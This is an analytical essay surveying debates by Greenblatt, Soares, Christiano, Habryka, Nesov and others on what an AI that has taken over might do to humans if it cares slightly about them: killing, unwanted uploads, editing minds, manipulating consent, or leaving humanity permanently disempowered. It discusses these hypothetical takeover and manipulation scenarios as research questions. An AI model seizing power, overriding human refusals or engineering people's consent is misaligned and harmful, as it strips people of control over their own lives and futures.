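One reader asked when during its development the AI had lost the principle that it should not kill all the humans, since its training text must have included many arguments for that principle. Training would have encouraged both harmlessness and a liking for human approval, but in the story only the liking for approval lasts. Greenblatt also remarked that the mass killing adds almost nothing to the AI's chance of taking over, because by then it has already won. The scenario illustrates how an AI could retain a strong interest in something about humans and be no safer for them, though it can't show that any of this is likely.

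### Uploads and the line of death

The best reason to regard an upload as the same person is that it would have that person's memories, character and plans, and would remember going in for the scan. People survive the gradual replacement of most of the atoms in their bodies, so their identity doesn't seem to depend on the particular matter. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with devices that did the same job, it would be hard to say which replacement killed the patient. The main difficulty is that a person could be copied. If a scan left the brain intact, the original person would still be alive when the upload started running, and would be unlikely to agree to be killed because a copy existed. An AI could also run two uploads from one scan, and two people can't both be the one who was scanned. Some philosophers conclude that survival does not require being strictly the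 same person, and that a copy with the right memories is as good. Others doubt that a program would have any experiences, in which case uploading everyone would kill everyone and leave only good imitations.

Greenblatt's definition of death avoids most of this, because it depends on what people would accept on reflection. An unwanted upload counts as a death even if the person objects only to how the AI treats them afterwards. So does a drastic change to a living person, such as rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. The definition works well for counting people who suffer something about as bad as death. It is odd as an account of death itself, because whether someone died in the scanner could depend on what happened to the upload years later.

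The condition about reflection gives the AI a lot of latitude. One of Greenblatt's readers imagined an AI that makes people choose between death, life in a shelter, and an upload with a thousand times the shelter's standard of living. Most might choose the upload, but the reader thought this would be ambiguous consent at best. The reader added that an AI could reasonably claim to know what someone would want after thinking about it for a month, and upload them without asking. Greenblatt admitted that such cases are messy, but he thought it natural for an AI with any concern for people not to upload those who regard it as death, since keeping them physically alive would take only slightly more of its resources.

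Soares thought the ordinary concept of death breaks down in many of these futures. In a reply to Greenblatt, reposted in the LessWrong discussion *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, he asked what to say if an AI sells several copies of the same person, if a copy first runs in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or if the aliens distort the mind before restoring it. He considered most such outcomes close enough to death that a warning about AI need not mention them. Another participant suspected that many people would find them worse than death. Religious people who expect their souls to live on, for instance, might rather die than wake up as uploads that an AI had traded to aliens.

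These disagreements affect the forecasts. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimate to about a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill most people or do something similarly bad to them. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25 per cent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

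### Humans edited to suit the AI

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if an AI somehow acquired a humanlike wish to preserve nature. They start with parasites such as botflies and screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals from the inside and cause them extreme pain. Few people with the technology to change this would insist on preserving it exactly as it is. They might engineer the larvae to release an anaesthetic, or the adults to lay their eggs in plants.

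An AI might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent. It could then preserve humanity as people would preserve the flies, by producing "a new breed of humans that have music or loneliness edited out of them", or by making more complicated changes that nobody can predict.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because people would edit screwworms mainly to spare the animals the worms eat, while music doesn't obviously harm anyone. An AI would have to dislike music itself or regard it as a defect in the humans. Loneliness is a better example, because an AI could remove it out of something like sympathy. Some people would welcome the change, but loneliness is part of why people seek each other out, so their descendants might be content without having any friends.

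In the twentieth century, the United States drove screwworms out of the country by releasing vast numbers of sterilised flies, not by editing the species. If that is how people treat a species whose habits they can't stand, it may be optimistic to expect AIs to edit humans rather than eliminate them.

An AI could also edit humanity without altering anyone now alive. Breeders produced corgis from wolves over many generations, with each animal only slightly different from its parents. An AI could adjust human children in the same way and let every generation live out its natural life. This would not count as death under Greenblatt's definition, which concerns what happens to each person. The change might not be apparent at the level of the species either until it was very large.

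### New beings modelled on humans

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he compared this to people who set out to preserve the environment and might also end the suffering of wild animals, or adjust nature to their own taste. An AI that cared about humanity in this way would end up with an optimised facsimile of humans, which he did not count as survival. He later wrote to Greenblatt that existing people "probably wouldn't be the optimum" for whatever weak preferences about humans an AI had.

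A participant in the 2024 thread described how an AI that sincerely liked humans could still alter them. The participant suggested that someone who loves their country's culture would still change a great deal if they could rewrite it in every detail. The result would keep everything that person had liked, but others who loved the same culture might find it appalling. Many dog lovers would make dogs more obedient and less messy, and some would be happy with reprogrammable robots. An AI could likewise break its idea of a human into features and build something that scored better on each one it valued. In the participant's most extreme example, it fills the universe with copies of people's momentary states of mind, frozen in bliss.

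The participant allowed, as one large exception, that people don't want to take their friends apart and reassemble them to suit their own taste. This shows that a mind can care about particular individuals and not only about their features. The participant did not expect AIs to care about humans this way, because human friendship developed under a lot of cultural pressure that AI training does not reproduce.

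Imitations of humans might also take fewer resources than living ones. A reader of the Redwood Research notes compared an AI's wish for living humans to a wish for a pet, which a plush toy can satisfy, and thought that fakes can satisfy many human desires. Another reader pictured low-fidelity simulated humans who spend all day telling the AI how amazing its work is. But most people who want a dog would not accept a toy, even a realistic one, if they knew it was a toy. Whether an AI would accept imitations depends on whether it wants certain sights and sounds or the people themselves. A developer could not easily tell which it wants just by watching how it behaves towards real people.

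### Existing beings against possible ones

An AI might care about the wrong features of humans, but Oliver Habryka was more worried that one which really did care about others would stop favouring those who already exist. He compared "existing weak beings" to the gods of an earlier society, as a category that may not survive better understanding. He thought that after enough reflection, he himself would probably give people alive in 2022 no special consideration over beings who could have lived instead and seemed more worth caring about.

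Habryka saw this as a result of working out what kindness means, not as giving it up for something else. He argued that the instinct behind kindness is vague, and that a mind that thinks hard enough has to make it precise. He did not know, for example, what it means for a rat to want something, so on reflection he might care about an idealised rat that is not much like any real one. An AI trained on text might do the same with people. Its ideal human could be a mental process that was even better than humans at producing the kind of text found on the internet. He suspected that few such ideals would still count as human by his standards. He also expected different minds to reach very different conclusions, and took uncertainty about his own as evidence.

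Christiano replied that Habryka was describing impartiality between creatures who exist and creatures who do not yet exist. This impartiality is central to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, but Christiano considered it very rare among people. It is also unusually demanding, because someone who held it would not leave existing creatures even a trillionth of the resources if possible creatures could use them better. Habryka objected that impartiality was only one of many ways versions of the concept could differ.

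Greenblatt took Habryka to be implying that humans, after reflection, would cause their own extinction to free resources for something better, and he found this implausible. He could imagine deciding that his own copies should cease to exist in favour of something better, but partly because he already accepts that his wiser self should make that decision. He would probably still want to keep alive anyone who preferred not to die, and he expected most people to agree, even if they got nothing in return. He added that many people might make binding commitments before they finished reflecting, and their present attitudes would then continue to shape the future.

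Nobody can test what people would want after thinking for a thousand years. Their present behaviour supports Greenblatt's view, since hardly anyone believes that a doctor may kill a patient to make room for a happier one. But this evidence about humans applies to AIs only if the AIs' concern for others, supposing they have any, is closer to that of ordinary people than to that of strict utilitarians.

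An impartial AI would have a lot to gain from replacing people. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes assumed that a future computer could perform 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs a hundred times that mass to live in minimal comfort, the same matter could perform nearly 10³⁹ operations in one second. The participant estimated that all existing computers would need about 3 billion years to perform that many. If an upload took 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a rough guess, the matter that supports one person could run nearly 10²⁴ uploads.

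The participant concluded that people with bodies had no chance of surviving a takeover. The argument applies to uploads too, because an impartial AI could also replace them with better minds. Another reader admitted that the reasoning seemed to apply to human values as well, and that on reflection they might prefer a universe without biological humans. Greenblatt answered with the case of aliens who live on their own planet and don't want anyone to turn it into a computer. He doubted that humans would do anything as bad for such aliens as death. A third reader suspected that humans would upload the aliens anyway, because the same matter could then support many more minds.

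In 2026, another LessWrong writer argued that an AI could reach the same result by extending a principle many people already use. People often justify putting humans before animals by citing humans' greater intelligence, richer experience, or ability to make art. An AI that adopted this principle could design beings who exceed humans on every count, with more capacity for happiness and no mental illness. The principle would then put those beings before humans. If they mattered enough, delaying their creation would seem a serious moral loss, and the AI might give humans as little thought as dam builders give the squirrels in a valley they are about to flood.

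The writer warned that such an AI would give reassuring answers in ordinary cases, such as saving a human before a puppy or making sensible decisions about hospital budgets. Its principle would lead it to act against humans only once it could create the superior beings.

Someone could reply that all minds above a certain level count equally, however clever they are. The writer objected that an AI might then use all its resources to make as many minds as possible just above that level, and that nobody knows how to count minds that can merge and later split. An AI might also hold that making existing people happy matters more than creating happy people. The writer thought this would still leave many routes to the disaster described in the paper, but it would at least rule out the most direct one, which is killing people merely to make room for others.

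The writer proposes building AIs committed specifically to humanity's continuation, much as a nation defends its own people without first proving that they deserve it more than anyone else. That would block the argument from superior beings. But an AI could fulfil that commitment by keeping just 4,000 people alive in a space habitat, so its designers would also have to commit it to the people already alive.

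## Helping weaker beings, and on whose terms

In his reply to Christiano, Soares used fish to explain why an AI that cared about humans might still be bad for them. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend the $5 on satisfying those preferences in a way that eventually raised the fish to a higher state and taught them the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people would treat a young alien species similarly, teaching the aliens friendship rather than fulfilling their desires or leaving them to mature.

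Christiano, in the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, spelled out what he took Soares and Habryka to be implying. People may be nice to fish in some sense, but if the fish could see the future that people would make for them with a billionth of human resources, they would find it as objectionable as people find being murdered. Christiano did not believe this about people. But it is the worry about AI with the roles changed, and as an argument about AI it goes like this:

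1. The AI cares slightly about what humans want.
2. Caring about what humans want can take many forms.
3. Humans would endorse the results of only a few of those forms.
4. The AI's other values pull its choice away from those few.
5. So the outcome is bad for humans.

Neither man set it out this way, and Soares doubts that an AI would care about humans even slightly. The rest of his argument is for people who think it would. He accepts that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences "in precisely the right way" would have a decent chance of giving people now alive an enjoyable future. The two men disagree about how precise the AI would have to be.

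### Five ways to give someone what she wants

Suppose an AI cares slightly about Anna, who is sixty, smokes twenty cigarettes a day, says she wants to quit, and has just quarrelled with her brother.

The AI could grant her wishes. On the night of the quarrel, she wishes she never had to think about her brother again, and the AI removes every memory of him. She would have taken the wish back by morning, but without those memories she doesn't know there is anything to undo.

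In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter. Humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for its destruction. Among 8 billion people this would probably not take long. If only one person in a billion would ever make such a wish, the chance that nobody does is

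(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≈ 0.0003, where *n* is 8 billion

or about one in 3,000. In another of their examples, the AI separates people so that they can't kill each other, and all but the most careful ruin their own minds or lives instead. If one wish in a thousand were ruinous and a person made one a year, that person would have only an even chance of getting through 700 years.

The AI could instead ask Anna what she wants and act on her answer. A participant in the 2024 thread pointed out that people may answer differently if they have an hour to think and can consult their friends. Given the hour, Anna says she wants to stop smoking, make up with her brother and go on living in her town as it is. The AI removes her craving, helps her make up with her brother, and keeps the town exactly as it is for ten thousand years. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version of this for the whole species, in which an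 AI governs humanity by the values of the 2020s no matter how badly people outgrow them. An AI could avoid holding people to outdated wishes by asking again every few years.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result *revealed preferences*. Anna buys cigarettes every day and spends five hours a day on her phone. An AI that went only by her choices would ignore anything she said about wanting to stop. It might give her harmless cigarettes and a phone she could hardly bear to put down, and she would probably welcome the cigarettes but not the phone. People also make choices out of spite, so an AI that catered to everyone's choices would help them take revenge on each other.

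*Extrapolated volition* is what Anna would want if she knew more, thought longer and were more like the person she wishes to be. An AI that acted on it would help her stop smoking. It might also find out that the quarrel began with a message she misread, and tell her.

Finally, the AI could leave her alone. Anna stays in her town, keeps smoking, continues her quarrel, and dies of lung cancer at seventy-one, although the AI could have cured her with almost no effort. Nobody has tampered with her mind, and she has lived as she would have if the AI did not exist.

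Soares asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would have the baby age. A baby wants milk, warmth and somebody to hold it, and it never asks to grow up. The AI could keep it a contented baby for a million years, and the baby would not object. If the AI left it alone, the baby would die within days. Parents avoid both outcomes by acting in the interests of the adult the child will become, and most adults are glad that they did.

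People already care for each other in all five of these ways, and they lead to very different lives even for one ordinary woman with ordinary problems.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) explained the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Fred wanted box A only because he guessed wrong, so in a sense he wants box B.

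This example involves correcting a single fact, but others involve more. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

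He measured an extrapolation's distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the result seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky proposed that a friendly AI should act where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagined an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive could understand. On that basis, he would have the AI stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes,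 but not fill people's lives with cheesecake. An introduction to the idea, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes a remark that he wanted the AI to keep the options open rather than choose between them where the extrapolation leads to several different results.

This plan was meant for an AI that people had built successfully, and nobody could make an AI follow it after a takeover. Soares thinks humans would still need something like it, because most people don't yet realise that they could prefer their extrapolated volition to more haphazard help that would leave them "unrecognizable and broken".

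Extrapolation also gives the helper the most room for abuse, since an AI could do almost anything to Anna and claim that a wiser Anna would approve. Yudkowsky recognised this danger among humans, and thought people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's friends should accept his decision. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

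But Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to genies. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. Friends can usually let each other decide because few of their decisions are fatal. An AI that could grant any wish would have to be more careful than a friend, and people would have less reason to trust its care.

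### How bad a near miss would be

Yudkowsky and Soares call caring about humans in the right way "a small, narrow target" and think barely missing it would probably be catastrophic. In an older thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, a superintelligence has every human value except a liking for novelty, and makes people live the same best day forever. They use it to show how much damage one missing value might do, though they consider the outcome itself implausible because engineers who could get everything else right could surely get novelty right too. Habryka similarly told Greenblatt that an AI which cares about other beings' preferences in a way you don't endorse "doesn't actually get you anything".

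The If Anyone Builds It supplement lists seven forms of care that go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions, and the list doesn't show how likely each form is. To conclude that a bad form is likely because there are many of them, we would need to know which forms an AI's training favours, and nobody does.

Christiano disagreed about the target. He was asking whether a mind that tried to help a weaker creature would end up doing something the creature considered as bad as death, not whether an AI would work out humanity's extrapolated volition. Many outcomes fall far short of that volition but are still much better than death. Anna's death at seventy-one is far from what a wiser Anna would choose, but she would much prefer living until then to being killed at sixty.

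The third premise therefore has two meanings. If "endorse" means "choose as the best use of the resources", few forms of care would be endorsed, and Soares is right. If it means "prefer to being killed", many more would be. Proving the premise only in the first sense can't show that survival would be as bad as extinction.

Another participant made a similar point about the fish. Someone who wants to help fish might be unsure whether to make them feel as good as possible, keep them in surroundings like their natural ones, or interfere with them as little as possible. The participant thought this person could probably still find an option that is better than killing the fish by all three standards. One example is curing them of a painful parasite and otherwise leaving them where they are. The fish would feel better and keep their habitat, and the treatment would interfere with them less than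 killing them would.

This works if the helper is unsure which standard is correct, or is content with a result that is good enough by all of them. It is less reassuring if the helper wants the best result by one standard alone. A helper that cared only about how fish feel might keep their brains in tanks and stimulate them. The participant also saw no reason why a powerful AI could not have a simple rule against doing horrible things to others for tiny gains. An AI with such a rule would not need a precise account of what fish, or humans, want.

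### Asking first

Christiano thought Soares was overlooking that ordinary people who try to help some creatures, and find that the creatures really dislike the help, try something else. He imagined a weak alien species discussing the humans who were about to arrive. One alien hopes that the humans care a tiny bit and will let the aliens get on with their lives on a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will transform it in a way that is as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second alien was wrong about people, because although some utilitarians might do this, at least if they didn't think about it much, most people would ask the aliens, learn that they didn't want it, and not do it.

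He added that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually have ideas about autonomy and self-determination. They don't have to calculate what the other person would want after ideal reflection, and neither would an AI.

The rule of asking first and stopping when she objects would spare Anna a good deal of harm. She would complain about the phone within a week and about the unchanging town within a century or so. But she would never complain about the missing memories of her brother, because without them she is no longer someone who would mind. The rule works only if the help leaves people able to notice what is wrong with it.

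Soares answered along these lines, picturing creatures with inconsistent preferences who approve of each step of the help but end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. Suppose Anna is so pleased to have lost her craving that she asks the AI to remove her grief for her father, then her boredom, and later her irritation with her neighbours. The AI checks with her before each change, and she always says yes. Each request comes from the woman the previous change produced, and after thirty of them she sits alone in a room and wants nothing.

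He described the general problem as giving people "power before wisdom". He wrote that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some might permanently commit themselves to one if they had the power. He suspected that humans would make the same mistake with aliens, and would find it hard to give them power and wisdom in the right way without extrapolating what the aliens want.

One reader of the exchange asked why the worst outcome wouldn't be leaving the aliens alone, since someone who is afraid of ruining them by giving them power can choose not to give it. The reader also thought that a person who cares about the aliens' preferences can care about how the aliens would like to reflect on those preferences. On this view, doing right by someone means doing what that person would consider right by them.

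The AI could also protect Anna from Soares's chain of requests in a fairly simple way. Before granting the first one, it could show her the woman in the room and ask whether she wants to head in that direction. In Yudkowsky's terms this takes a short-distance extrapolation, since Anna at sixty can understand the picture and answer for herself. The AI could also make changes slowly and keep them reversible. Soares is right that asking about one step at a time is not enough, but an AI that wanted to fix this could do so without solving the philosophy of human preferences.

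### What the helper would prefer

Soares had another reason to think that even a sincere helper would choose badly. He wrote that an AI might not spend even a trillionth of its resources on something, small as that share sounds, and that the obvious reason would be "something even better" right next to it. In his example, he can afford to spend $5 on helping the fish, but the same $5 would also buy fish that he likes more.

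This weakens the argument that keeping humans takes almost no resources. Say an AI gives each possible human future a score,

*a* × *W* + *b* × *T*

where *W* is how far people get what they want, *T* is how well they suit the AI's taste, and *a* and *b* are the weights it gives to each. Leaving people as they are scores 1 for *W* and 0.5 for *T*. Editing them scores 0.9 for *W* and 1 for *T*. Both futures use the same resources, so the expense makes no difference. The AI will edit people if 0.5*b* is greater than 0.1*a*, which means if *b* is more than a fifth of *a*. When *a* is a trillionth, a fifth of a trillionth is enough.

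Christiano argued that an AI that cared very slightly about humans would save them, because it would have so little reason not to. But if the AI is choosing between two kinds of human future, a very slight preference about what humans should be like is enough to make it change them. This calculation fails if *b* is zero. An AI that gave some weight to what humans want, but had no preference about what they should be like, would gain nothing by changing them. So the fourth premise requires an AI that has preferences about humans as well as concern for them. That is plausible for a system that developers trained on human writing and human approval, but it is a further assumption.

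Soares considered the objection that resources would be so plentiful that people could make two copies of an alien civilisation, fulfilling the desires of one and teaching friendship to the other. He was sceptical but did not explain why.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about AIs that pick up many preferences from their surroundings. They grant for the sake of argument that one of these might be for "free people getting what they want". But they argue that an AI's preferences would affect each other, just as people's wish to preserve nature competes with their wish to make it less cruel.

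A commenter on the 2023 essay was quite confident that they would still respect the preferences of weak beings after long reflection, and described a moral obligation to the "artistic intent of bacterial genomes". The commenter said that all bacteria should survive, but that they should also go vegan and eat something equivalent to their previous food. This was presumably a joke, but it unintentionally illustrates how a well-meaning helper may still insist on changing the beings it helps.

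People have already done to wolves roughly what Soares would like to do for fish. Over thousands of years, they turned some wolves into dogs, which enjoy human company and now outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one. Many dogs live well. But people also bred pugs and bulldogs for flat faces that they found appealing, and many of those dogs struggle to breathe. The breeders were mostly fond of dogs, but they also cared how the dogs looked, and the dogs could not tell them what it was like to live with a flat face.

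Experiments on people who make decisions for others give some support to both sides. In *What Motivates Paternalism*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) let some participants decide which payments, and on which dates, other people could choose between. The deciders often removed options that would tempt an impatient person, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that the choosers would benefit. They acted as if they wanted to bring other people's choices into line with their own ideals, and did not mainly remove options they wished they could resist themselves. This is a small example of what Soares suspected, that people who want to do right by weaker beings also want to tilt the outcome toward their own preferences.

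Another study, *Free to Fail* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023), tested a situation very close to Fred's boxes. Members of the American public watched somebody who was mistaken about the available options and was about to choose against their own preferences. The study had 14,000 participants, according to Urban (2025) in *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic preferences*. Only a minority of the spectators took the person's choice away, and far more were willing to provide information. These results are much closer to Christiano's picture of ordinary people.

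The two results may be compatible. When the other person had made a factual mistake, most helpers pointed it out and let them decide, but helpers often overruled people who merely had tastes they thought unwise. If this holds more generally, help becomes more intrusive as the helper's values differ more from those of the person being helped, so an AI with strange values would be likely to help intrusively. But the stakes in both studies were small, and neither tested whether the helpers would have carried on after the other person protested.

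Commenters also disagreed about whether an AI's concern would last as it became more powerful. One argued that a mind with any kindness would not change itself in ways it could predict would horrify it, so it would steer towards something recognisably kind. Habryka replied that he expected the AI's reflection to seem reasonable to the AI but horrifying to him. He said he had already seen this happen with humans, since many people in the effective altruism movement have come to believe that only pleasure and pain matter, after reflection that deeply horrifies him but not them.

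That is a good reply to the claim that kindness protects itself, and it shows why asking first is so important to Christiano's case. An AI whose idea of kindness had gone wrong could find out only if it kept asking people and gave their answers some weight.

Another participant thought an AI might have a trillionth of a wish to exercise arbitrary power over others, along with its trillionth of kindness. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He said he had only been disputing the claim that it would not care what happens to them.

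### Leaving humans alone

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, proposed that kindness to weaker beings start from strict non-intervention. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed computation, give it a fixed amount of computing power, and let it run indefinitely. He thought it was a mistake to start from satisfying preferences, because that naturally leads people to discuss how to intervene and how to avoid missing any improvement.

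He called this a first approximation. Contact with the outside can corrupt a society, but a sealed society can also destroy itself. Humanity's present danger from AI, he noted, is not "beamed in from outer space". The next step is to work out which outside influences are appropriate for a particular being. Some researchers study this as the problem of *boundaries* or *membranes*, asking what separates a person, a cell or a society from its environment, and which environments it can interact with without losing its character. A helper that respected such a boundary could still offer people things, as long as they found the options acceptable and it did not manipulate them into accepting.

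Non-intervention is attractive because it takes little understanding. An AI would not have to decide what Anna really wants, and its own tastes would be less likely to affect her. It would still have to decide where to put the boundary. A boundary around each person would protect people from each other but might also separate them. A boundary around all of humanity would leave people free to fight wars and oppress each other with no hope of outside help. In an extreme example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI uploads everyone into a simulated world and then leaves them alone. The first people who learn to control the simulation rule "some lonely clump of computers" as dictators until the stars die out.

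Ordinary tyrants grow old, lose wars and depend on people who may turn on them. A dictator who controlled the simulation might have none of these problems. An AI that wanted to leave people alone would therefore have to design their world so that nobody could take permanent control of it, and that would require making some decisions about how people should live.

The AI would also have a selfish reason to interfere, which is to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. A boundary with that one exception might still be a good deal for humans, who would lose the freedom to build dangerous machines but keep most of the freedoms they have now. But an AI that inspected every computer to enforce this would learn a great deal about people, and it would have to keep to that purpose for a very long time.

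### What Soares conceded

Soares first guessed that most forms of care would leave people dead, but he shifted slightly after Christiano persuaded him that minds might commonly end up with preferences about existing beings. He thought this supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a random, badly built AI would keep humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers". It might also confine them and, within the limits it had set, give them power before they had wisdom.

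Soares's "at least" one in a thousand is a small concession, but the wording allows for a higher figure, and he said he did not know where he would end up. Another participant replied that they already expected humans to survive and be warped, unless trade with distant civilisations that care about humans made things better.

Soares and Christiano still disagreed about which form of care a mind would find natural. Soares could believe that many minds would come to something like "grant all their wishes within a budget". He was much more sceptical of "do right by them in an intuitively reasonable way", which he thought people find simple only because they are people. Christiano didn't think it took a special kind of mind to notice a creature's objections and stop. He probably has the stronger argument on the narrow question of avoiding outcomes as bad as death, because a mind can recognise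 a refusal without sharing many human values. His case is weaker if the help gradually changes the person who would have to refuse.

### Humans are not fish

People who help fish can't ask them whether they would like to learn friendship, so they have to guess, and their own tastes easily influence the guess. An AI helping humans could ask everyone on Earth, in their own languages, as often as it liked. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and Christiano included it in his example by giving the weaker species the ability to communicate clearly.

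Helpers may ignore weaker beings even when those beings can say what they want. For more than a century, the Canadian government and churches ran boarding schools that separated some 150,000 Indigenous children from their families to teach them Christianity and English or French. Many officials believed they were helping. Parents objected, and some hid their children, but from 1920 the law allowed the government to compel attendance. These helpers were the same species as the people they harmed and could have understood them.

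A superintelligence could also make refusal less meaningful while still respecting it. If it could predict how Anna would respond to every way of asking a question, it could choose one that made her say yes. Her consent would protect her only if the AI did not try to produce it, and she would have no way to check whether it had.

Humans also built and trained the AI, whereas fish had no part in making or training people. Developers train AI systems on human language and reward them for following instructions, including instructions to stop. If some concern for humans survived a takeover, it might take the form of a habit of asking humans first and accepting a refusal. Better understanding alone would not reassure Soares, because he doubted that an AI would act on what humans want even if it could work out what that was.

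An AI that has seized power, however, has already overridden the most important refusal humans could make. It might still respect smaller refusals, just as a state that conquers a country may let the inhabitants keep their religion. An AI that cared only slightly about people would act this way, because its care could change its decisions only when little was at stake. People therefore could not infer from its restraint in small things that it would listen if they asked for something it wanted to keep.

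The power gap could also be wider than the one between people and fish. Conservationists do some of their harm because they lack resources, as when the managers of Devils Hole moved pupfish out of a comfortable tank because the wild population was about to disappear. A superintelligence would rarely face such a choice. But an AI might be able to change Anna's desires in an afternoon. No wildlife agency can do that to a fish, and dog breeders needed thousands of years to change what wolves want, working with whatever differences the puppies happened to show.

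## When a small share is a loss

Suppose the AI makes none of the mistakes that worried Soares. Everyone who was alive at the takeover is still alive ten thousand years later. Anna has made up with her brother and lives by the sea, and nobody has altered her mind. Humanity holds a trillionth of the reachable universe and will never hold more, though that share makes each person richer than any state has ever been.

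People could still object that the shares are grossly unequal, that they live at the AI's discretion, or that humanity has lost most of what it might have become. These objections rest on different ideas, and an AI could fully address one without addressing the others.

### Why this might be the default

Vladimir Nesov, who suggested that helpers start from strict non-intervention, thinks a future like this is the most likely one if AI development continues on its present course. He begins his essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) by arguing that the species dying out under human pressure today are mostly those that are costly to save. He also expects that a mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to treat them as people treat farm animals.

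Nesov assumes only that the AI would rather not let humanity die out when saving it is safe and takes almost no resources. People would presumably feel the same about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, and he thinks training on human text might give an AI at least that much concern. An AI that decided to keep humans would have ample skill and technology, so it could do so as well as physics allows. It would be short only of matter and energy, so Nesov expects those to be the only things humans lack. In the discussion that followed, he guessed that humanity had a 2 per cent chance of getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. He gave perhaps 1 per cent to futures that warp people against their wishes, which leaves about 77 per cent for comfortable disempowerment.

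One reader called this a very fragile equilibrium. If the AIs valued humans slightly less, humans would die out, and if they valued them slightly more, humans would get real power. Whether that is right depends on how the AI's concern responds to size. Let *s* be the humans' share. If the AI values both its own share and theirs in strict proportion to size, it will give everything to whichever it values more, and the reader is right. But suppose each doubling of the humans' share matters to it as much as the last one did. It then maximises

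*w* ln *s* + (1 − *s*)

where *w* is the weight it gives to humans. The best choice is *s* = *w*. An AI with a weight of a trillionth gives a trillionth, one with a weight of a billionth gives a billionth, and nothing sudden happens in between.

Another reader worried that in the early years an impatient AI might want the biosphere's matter before it could upload people. Nesov granted that the AI would have to start wanting to preserve humanity while there was still something to preserve. He added that a stingy AI could kill everyone now alive instead of uploading them, then restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He defines "the future of humanity" as whatever minds and developments grow out of present civilisation, so his 77 per cent is not a forecast of what would happen to Anna herself.

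In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also calls disempowerment the baseline, even if developers succeed in making AIs do what their users want. He expects people to hand over power voluntarily, a little at a time, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive for long afterward. Dung uses the term even more broadly in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, counting extinction as a form of permanent disempowerment, which makes it harder to single out the case Nesov wants to discuss.

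### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that economic equality has no moral importance in itself, and that what matters is whether each person has enough. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, with only forty units available. If the medicine were shared equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. He thought that people who are disturbed by the gap between rich and poor are really disturbed that the poor have too little, since the gap between the comfortable and the very rich rarely troubles anyone.

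For Frankfurt, someone has enough money if they are content with what they have, or if more money would not cure whatever still makes them unhappy. This is a higher standard than having barely enough to live on, and Anna easily meets it. San Marino has less than a millionth of the Earth's land, but hardly anyone thinks that larger countries wrong it by being larger.

A small share might eventually be a loss for Anna, because with a larger one she could live longer. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, writes that when people can run on computers or repair their bodies indefinitely, the amount of life available to them is proportional to the resources they control. At the low end of Ord's count of stars, a trillionth of the universe gives each person an eighth of a star. If that star were as heavy as the Sun and she could turn all of her share's mass into energy,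 Anna could use a megawatt for about 7 × 10³² years. According to Nesov, people on a small share also could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing.

Frankfurt's answer would depend on what Anna wants. If she is content after a billion years, she loses nothing she cares about under the limit. If she has come to love a branch of mathematics that needs a computer the size of a galaxy, she no longer has enough, even though she is extremely rich. Few people want such things today, but nobody knows what they would want after a billion years, so we can't be sure that a fixed share would stay sufficient, even on Frankfurt's view.

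Egalitarians disagree with Frankfurt. Many hold that it is bad in itself for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and few distributions could be more unequal than this one. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the *levelling-down objection* to such views. If the AI destroyed nearly all its stars, the shares would become more equal and nobody would be better off, yet these egalitarians must say the change was an improvement in one respect. Some, including Larry Temkin, accept this and add that the change could still be bad overall.

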